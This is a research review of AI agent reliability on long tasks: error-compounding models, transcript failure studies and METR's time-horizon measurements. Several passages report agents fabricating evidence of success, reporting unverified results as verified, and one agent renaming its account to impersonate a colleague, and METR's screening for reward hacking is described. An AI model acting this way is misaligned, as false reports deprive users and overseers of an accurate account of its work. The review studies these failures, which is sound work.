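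*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that this problem affects curves like METR's in general. If the 80% length is less than a quarter of the 50% length, the curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task. Zhao also simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53, which would have looked like a steeper fall in hazard than the one Ord reported.

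### The Project Euler comparison

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential curve on a different kind of task: mathematical problems from the website Project Euler, which usually require both an insight and a computer program. The data covered 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 combinations of model and settings. The human time for each problem was an average of the five fastest recorded solutions. The site measures time from when a problem is published, so slower times may come from people who started late.

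For each of the 22 combinations with enough data, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential curve starting at 100%. The median R², the share of the variation between groups that the curve explained, was 0.92. R² ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 0.99 for GPT-5.4.

They also fitted METR-style logistic curves to the same attempts. GPT-5.4's 50% length was similar under both methods, at 4.07 hours with the exponential curve and 4.28 with the logistic. Second place went to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the exponential curve (3.23 hours, against 2.95 for Claude Opus 4.6) but to Claude Opus 4.6 with the logistic (3.38 hours, against 2.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

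These fits only moderately support a constant hazard. Each R² is calculated from at most six points. Holmes and Schmitt had to drop groups with no successes because zero has no logarithm, and this removed some of the evidence from the hardest problems. Sorting the problems into five or eight groups instead of six changed GPT-5.4's half-life to 3.76 or 5.01 hours. They also noted that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on a single insight, after which little can go wrong, so it is a poor test of long chains of steps.

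The logistic fits also show success falling more abruptly with length on Project Euler than on METR's tasks, perhaps because Project Euler's problems are more alike. Across the models tested without an added agent scaffold, the 80% length was about 0.3 to 0.6 of the 50% length, whereas METR's figures correspond to 0.17 to 0.25. Forecasters who apply the shape of the curve from one set of tasks to another could badly misjudge the task lengths at which models are highly reliable.

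### Where the assumptions fail

**Steps are not independent.** Sinha and colleagues gave models one number at a time to add to a running total, and told them to answer without writing their reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. A constant 99% accuracy per turn would have given an 86% chance. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, so past errors were one cause of new ones. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen models that reasoned before answering did not.

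Records of agents at work show a similar pattern. In software engineering, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that 40.4% of steps were wrong after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. Hard tasks probably explain part of this gap, since they produce more errors throughout. Clustering can also make p^n too pessimistic, because p^n assumes independent steps. If those two rates held in every run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong, and p^n would predict that 9% of 50-step runs contain no mistake. The true figure would be 22%, because the mistakes would be concentrated in fewer runs.

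**The same step can be harder in a longer task.** Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Agents given bigger jobs may also have more to read from the start, though Zhao's tests were not agent tasks.

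**Some errors do more damage than others.** A misspelled file name may force an agent to run one extra command, while a wrong plan can waste all the work that follows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three families of step-by-step tasks. For every model tested, success fell fastest on a cipher task, where one misapplied edit early on invalidated every later step. A single error rate per step doesn't capture these differences.

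**Some failures don't depend on task length.** Suppose an agent lacks a necessary skill for 20% of tasks at every length and follows the half-life model on the rest. Its success rate on tasks of length t is 0.8 × 2^(−t/h), which stays below 80% even on the shortest tasks. Better accuracy per step would lengthen the half-life h, but the agent would still fail the tasks that require the missing skill.

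METR's repeated runs suggest that much depends on whether a particular AI can do a particular task, and less on luck during the run. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at sets of runs in which the same AI attempted the same task. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A model based only on how long tasks take humans, which treated runs as independent, predicted about 60%.

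**Human time is only a proxy for the number of steps.** People quickly solve some spatial puzzles that AI systems can't, and they take hours over calculations that a program finishes immediately. Nguyen and Fithian found that even within METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rose as the human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

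### What success rates cannot reveal

Researchers who have only final results can fit a curve that predicts success on similar tasks within the range of lengths they tested. They can also calculate how much a lower error rate would help if the curve's assumptions held. But they generally cannot tell why success falls on longer tasks. Zhao showed that whenever an agent's success rate falls with task length, a model in which the early steps are equally hard at every length can reproduce the final results exactly, even if those steps are actually harder in longer tasks.

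Repeated runs narrow the possibilities but don't remove this problem. In the newer of two METR datasets, Zhao's main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, the opposite of Ord's revised view. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and left out those with estimated times, none of the ten models clearly showed a rising hazard. The apparent rise in the main analysis could also mean that longer tasks are harder from the first step.

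Evaluators need to know what happened during the run to separate these explanations. Zhao recommends recording at fixed checkpoints whether the agent is still on track, and running the same task at two lengths. Transcripts can also show whether the agent noticed a mistake and what it did next. In one of Zhao's experiments, giving the model the correct intermediate value and presenting steps 25 to 48 as a new task brought its error rate back to about the level of a short task. Splitting long tasks this way could make agents more reliable if someone can check the intermediate result.

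## Failure studies: what capabilities agents need for long tasks

To find out why agents fail at long tasks, researchers read transcripts of failed runs, mark where each run went wrong and sort the mistakes into types. Each common type points to something the agent needed to do and didn't. Studies of models from GPT-4 onward suggest seven capabilities:

| Capability | What it involves during a run |
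|---|---|
| Planning and choosing tools | Finding an approach that can work and suitable tools for each step |
| Reasoning within a step | Getting each calculation, inference or piece of code right |
| Keeping track of state | Remembering the goal, the findings so far and the current situation |
| Noticing and repairing errors | Recognizing that something went wrong and fixing the cause |
| Seeking missing information | Looking things up instead of guessing |
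| Checking the work | Comparing the result with what the task required |
| Knowing when to stop | Continuing while progress is possible, and no longer |

A single run can fail on several of these. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own administrator account in the company chat to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and was still waiting when the run ended 81 turns later. Searching the staff directory would have been a better plan, and a limit on waiting would have left time to try it.

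### METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. They gave each run one label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task early, often with an unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
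| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated actions fell from 39% of failures with GPT-4 to 6% with o1, a drop large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The difference in scaffolds may explain part of it. GPT-4's scaffold ran the one command the model proposed, while o1's had the model propose six, score them and run the best.

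The rise in early abandonment is less certain, since samples this small could produce it by chance. Even a real rise wouldn't show that o1 gave up more easily. Because o1 solved more tasks, its remaining failures came from harder ones, on which GPT-4 might have given up just as often.

### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs and examines what could have stopped them. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents with different roles answer research questions. The language model Claude read each full transcript and identified the earliest error that led to the final failure. It then followed that error to the point where the failure showed, noting any evidence that contradicted it and any attempt to fix it.

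In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure typically appeared much later. Across the whole sample, 42% of the original faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had made, and 11% were misread or lost observations. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or entirely different task.

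*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven 2025 models in three scaffolds. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the decisive error typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. Even if every step carried the same risk, the first serious mistake in a failed run would tend to come early, and agents often continue long after it. These figures therefore don't prove that the start of a task is the riskiest part.

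In 68 of the 95 runs in the November study, the transcript contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample understates how often teams repair mistakes, because a team that fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

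Claude also judged which safeguards would have detected the fault and been able to act on it:

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A precise statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |

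Returning the agents to a saved earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, so the agents would have repeated the error. These counts are judgments about what might have worked, because the researchers did not rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place.

A simple text search also found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's human annotators blamed some other agent for 21 of those 25 failures. Researchers need to remove such crashes before drawing conclusions about capabilities.

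### How far to trust the labels

People often disagree about what went wrong in a long transcript. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human coders reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first mistake. Two language models that sorted the mistakes into types reached 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for the detailed categories. Claims about planning errors in general are therefore much more reliable than claims about a specific kind of planning error.

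Zhao and colleagues report higher agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94, but both of their human coders started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar. The November study had no human coders. The starting points it assigned to the Who&When runs were within one step of the collection's human labels 59% of the time, though the two sets of labels are answers to slightly different questions.

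Searching for a decisive mistake can also mislead, because *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used fixed rules to measure how seven models framed problems, carried out solutions and used feedback on 36 long research and development tasks. Fixed rules apply the same standard to every run, but they miss whatever their designers didn't anticipate.

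Even perfect labels would not establish why an agent failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with the same model, prompt, tasks and token budget. Transcript coding helps researchers choose which component to test.

### Planning and choosing tools

Planning errors are easy to undercount because their consequences look like other errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, faulty actions such as invalid commands made up 45% of all mistakes, but about two-thirds of these actions followed from an earlier error. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning.

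To test planning alone, evaluators can run the same task with and without a correct plan in the prompt. The difference in success rate shows how much poor planning limited the agent, although an agent may do badly with a plan that doesn't suit its way of working. *Embo-Harness* (2026) instead tested an extra model call that broke each robot control task into subtasks before the agent started. The extra call took more time and did not improve performance. The models may already have planned well enough as they worked, or the extra plans may have been no better than their own.

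### Reasoning within a step

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiment to test execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to the total. Because the words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, any error had to come from carrying out the steps. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

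Sinha and colleagues also compared correct histories with ones that contained planted errors, which separated the effect of a long history on accuracy from the effect of earlier mistakes. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but were less accurate when the history contained errors.

The researchers then tried several remedies. For models that answered without reasoning first, showing only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the model needs nothing from earlier turns. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped little. Models that wrote out their reasoning were also told to recheck their previous total. This helped Gemma models in the early turns but filled their context window sooner. Qwen models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The Qwen reasoning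 models had already resisted planted errors without such instructions, perhaps because they did not look back at their earlier answers.

The task is much simpler than real agent work, which offers many possible actions and often several good plans. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed labeled failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% resembled the same pattern, in which errors lead to more errors. That estimate is rough because it depends on inferring the pattern from short descriptions of each failure.

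Newer models still struggle with long sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to trigger the next, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex. The test requires both planning and execution, so it doesn't show which of them failed.

### Keeping track of state

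*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) extended the execution test by scoring different kinds of memory separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without extended reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to copy and add some values, recognize codes it had seen before and write down how many records it had processed. In 20 runs the count was never wrong, but the error rate for recognizing repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200.

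When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs, while its work on the current record suffered little if at all. When Serval added 10 to one count in the history, the model carried the wrong number forward in every run. A reminder of the true count before each later record corrected the error within two steps. This supports Sinha and colleagues' finding that models build on their own past errors, but does not replicate it on a leading model. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count. A scaffold could supply them for a simple count, but not for a belief about why a program is crashing.

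According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by default replace the history with a summary when it outgrows the context window, though deleting old tool results can work about as well. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests this step in isolation by taking successful runs, shortening their history at an early, middle or late point, and having the agent finish the task from there. Because a second attempt can fail by chance, the fairest comparison is with the same run continued from its full history.

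Other 2026 studies removed one part of a memory system at a time, with mixed results:

- In *HyMem* (2026), removing memory management lowered success by 9.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.6 on another.
- *Remember When It Matters* (2026) separated the stored notes from the decision about when to remind the agent of them. On customer service tasks, the version with both did best on average.
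- *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) added a memory system with nothing learned in it to four models and found no measurable effect. Filling it with lessons from earlier runs clearly helped only one of the four.
- In *Embo-Harness*, deleting old observations saved time and left performance about the same.

These results are compatible, because memory matters only when a task requires earlier information that the agent can no longer see. A robot that can look at the table again doesn't need to remember what was on it. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests memory in simulated scientific research by asking late questions about early facts that the agent can't measure again, while limiting its history and notes. A leading model solved most single questions and short projects, but only 8 of 14 eight-stage projects, compared with 13 for a scripted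 solution. These tasks require planning as well as memory, so the gap doesn't measure either one alone.

### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents rarely catch their mistakes unprompted. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, they noticed their first mistake without a visible sign of trouble to alert them in only about one run in seven. Noticing a mistake and repairing it are separate skills. Software engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes and still solved the task in 72% of those runs, since failing tests often led them to a fix. Agents doing other computer work usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so better feedback may not explain the whole gap.

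Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures. Part of this difference comes from the method, which counted only responses made before a run became unrecoverable, so there was less time for a response to count in failed runs.

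The most direct way to test error recovery is to start the agent in a situation that already contains a mistake, as the CUA-Recovery benchmark does. Evaluators can then give an error message to some agents and not others, to distinguish the ability to fix a known problem from the ability to notice one.

### Seeking missing information

False assumptions that the agent hadn't checked were the most common cause of decisive errors in Zhao and colleagues' data, accounting for 31% of them. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program for running commands as an administrator is not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed and built everything elsewhere.

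METR saw the same habit in the models it tested for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. When agents had a file explaining how to use a software interface, they typically guessed the commands first and read the file only after an error. METR also included a fairly pure test of information gathering, in which agents had to work out a hidden function and were penalized for each query. These tasks were among the hardest for their length. For ordinary tasks, evaluators could put a necessary document in the prompt in half of the runs and leave it in a folder in the rest. If agents succeed more often when the document is in the prompt, they can use the information but often fail to look for it.

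### Checking the work

A mistake can stay hidden when the environment gives no feedback. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent's command to move into a project folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. It discovered the problem at step 23, when it tried to save its work and Git, the version control program, found no repository there. Listing the current folder at the start would have revealed the mistake.

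Zhao and colleagues found that agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, mostly after the run had become unrecoverable. An agent's own report is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check, especially late in a run.

Evaluators can test checking separately by giving a model a finished transcript and asking where the run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained for this task did better. When it chose the most promising of five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. Better checking can therefore improve results substantially, but this method requires several attempts per task, and choosing a good run is easier than fixing the mistakes in a bad one.

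### Knowing when to stop

Agents can stop too early, as o1 often did in METR's sample, or too late. Zhao and colleagues found that in 82% of failed runs, the agent continued long after it had any realistic chance of recovery. Fixing the wrong problem wasted the most steps, taking up 39% of those after that point.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents can predict and control their running time. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, in areas including coding, office work and research. Each agent first estimated how long a task would take, then did the task in a separate run without a time limit.

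| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83% | 3.8 times | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 66% | 2.9 times | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 63% | 2.6 times | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

Unlike people, who tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, agents tend to overestimate it. They estimated the length of finished runs much more accurately, but mostly by reading timestamps and other clues in the transcript. When those clues were removed, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4.

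In another experiment, researchers told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Swapping the two agents' scaffolds changed this gap very little, so the gap seems to come mainly from the models.

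Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 transcripts in which Astra had finished an agent task on time, and found that it did not always work the whole time. In 11 it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up.

Working for a requested length of time is therefore a different skill from judging whether more work would help. For all three agents, the longest time request produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks, so stopping early often didn't lower the score, but sometimes it lowered it a lot. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour, though each score comes from a single run.

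## Tests timed against human workers: the time horizon

Failure studies show why agents fail on long tasks, but not how long a task must be before they usually fail. To measure this, METR timed skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

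Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to track over several years. A score of 40% on one benchmark can't be directly compared with 40% on another, and the models of 2019 would have scored about zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take human workers gives a scale from seconds to days, which can cover all of these models.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

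METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* with 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied 7 difficult problems in machine learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours.
- METR wrote 66 new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, each a single step of a developer's work, so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023.

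Some examples show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program to do it |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

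In METR's judgment, tasks have to be about an hour long before they could be economically relevant projects in their own right.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Nearly all the attempts at the very short tasks succeeded, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks did.

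For most tasks, METR set the length to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had to use its researchers' estimates.

### From runs to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its results, describes how an evaluation works:

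1. METR connects the model to a scaffold and tries it on a small set of practice tasks, fixing problems that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
2. The agent attempts each task in a larger test set six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. The 2025 study used about eight attempts.
3. A program scores each attempt. Where a task has a continuous score, METR converts it to success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.
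4. Language models, keyword searches and people look for reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but broken tasks and infrastructure usually stretch this to at least one or two weeks.

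The curve has the form

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. Fitting the formula to each agent's results gives that agent's h and β. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that no one family dominates the fit.

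Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, which are one-fifth as long. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β × ln 5 must equal ln 4, which gives β = 1.386/1.609, or about 0.86. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.86 × (−ln 4), or about −1.19, and the success rate is σ(−1.19), or about 23%. The constant-hazard model gives only 6% for the same task.

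GPT-5 was close to this example when it came out. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's first estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less information.

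An agent with a two-hour time horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who wants to hand over one particular task will therefore learn more from trying the agent on it than from the horizon.

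METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace people who work eight-hour days. The people it times are new to the task, like recently hired employees, while most professionals know their projects well. The tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

A long task has to be a single piece of connected work. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems takes a person 1,000 hours, but METR would count it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people or agents could split the problems between them. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

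METR does not report a 99% horizon, although many employers would care more about that than about the 50% horizon. Estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and people's times on such tasks are hard to measure reliably. A few broken tasks could also spoil the estimate, because if one task in every hundred were impossible, no agent could complete more than 99% of them.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

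METR measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240), or about seven months. Requiring an 80% success rate made the horizons shorter but hardly changed the doubling time, which was 204 days.

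METR calculated the intervals by repeating the analysis 10,000 times with random samples of task families, tasks and runs. Each model's horizon was quite uncertain, but the errors were highly correlated across models. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend stays about the same. METR was therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

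The last models in the study suggested that growth might already be speeding up. The horizon of o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. METR also fitted two other curves to the horizons themselves, a straight line and a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

### Version 1.1

In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and updated 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily earn a high score without doing the work.

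| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the original suite differs from the published 207 days because it includes models released later in 2025. METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new suite, so the long-run trend for version 1.1 uses the old estimates for those models.

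The new suite made recent progress look faster even though the models were the same. It lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends on whether any bias in difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, though it doesn't depend much on whether the tasks are too easy or too hard overall.

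The starting year matters even more. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, put growth at ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the seven-month doubling trend. The doubling time since 2023 implies growth of about seven times a year, and the doubling time since 2024 implies about 17 times.

METR also moved to new test software, which let it check how much the set-up affected the results. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old set-up, probably because its scaffold suited them. These changes were well within the published intervals, but they are large enough to reverse the order of two models with similar horizons.

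### Running out of hard tasks

To find the length at which success falls to 50%, evaluators need tasks that the agent usually fails. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, they have to extend the curve beyond the data, and small changes in a few results can move the horizon by many hours. The first five estimates below come from METR's January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

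| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

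METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, 2026, so its current values for the first five models may differ somewhat.

The problem was already visible in Opus 4.5's result on the original suite, which had an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR did not believe that the top of that range reflected the model's real ability, and attributed the high figure to a lack of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones.

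This became urgent with Opus 4.6. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still found the individual task results impressive. By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

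On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. One reason is that people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated lengths, so a horizon in that range depends heavily on those estimates.

A month later METR could not set any upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR thought the results were consistent with progress at roughly the usual rate, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic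 supported this view. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion relied on judgment and the developer's information as well as test scores, so it is much weaker than one based on a task set that the model clearly fails.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 and presented new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR also tested models on more open-ended work that calls for judgment, and they did worse on it.

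The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. For a horizon this long, the interval matters as much as the central estimate, since Opus 4.6's interval already ranged from most of a working day to a week and a half.

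The plot also omits some models, because METR has limited capacity to test new releases and publishes time horizons only for public models. A missing model might be above or below the trend, and companies may be using stronger models internally.

Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each generation of benchmarks has to cost more than the last, and says that many academics found the roughly $100,000 cost of GPQA shocking in 2024. Timing humans adds a lot to the cost. If METR asked four people to attempt each of ten month-long tasks, at 160 hours per attempt, the attempts would take 6,400 hours, about two and a half times the total for the 2025 study, and many of them would fail.

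### Whose working time?

METR used a small set of issues from its own software projects to test how much familiarity with the code affects the time a task takes. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. At those rates, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

Agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. METR therefore recommends reading its horizons as the working time of a new hire or freelancer, which is reasonable because the agents also start without background knowledge. An employer who compares an agent's two-hour horizon with two hours of an experienced employee's work could thus greatly overestimate the agent.

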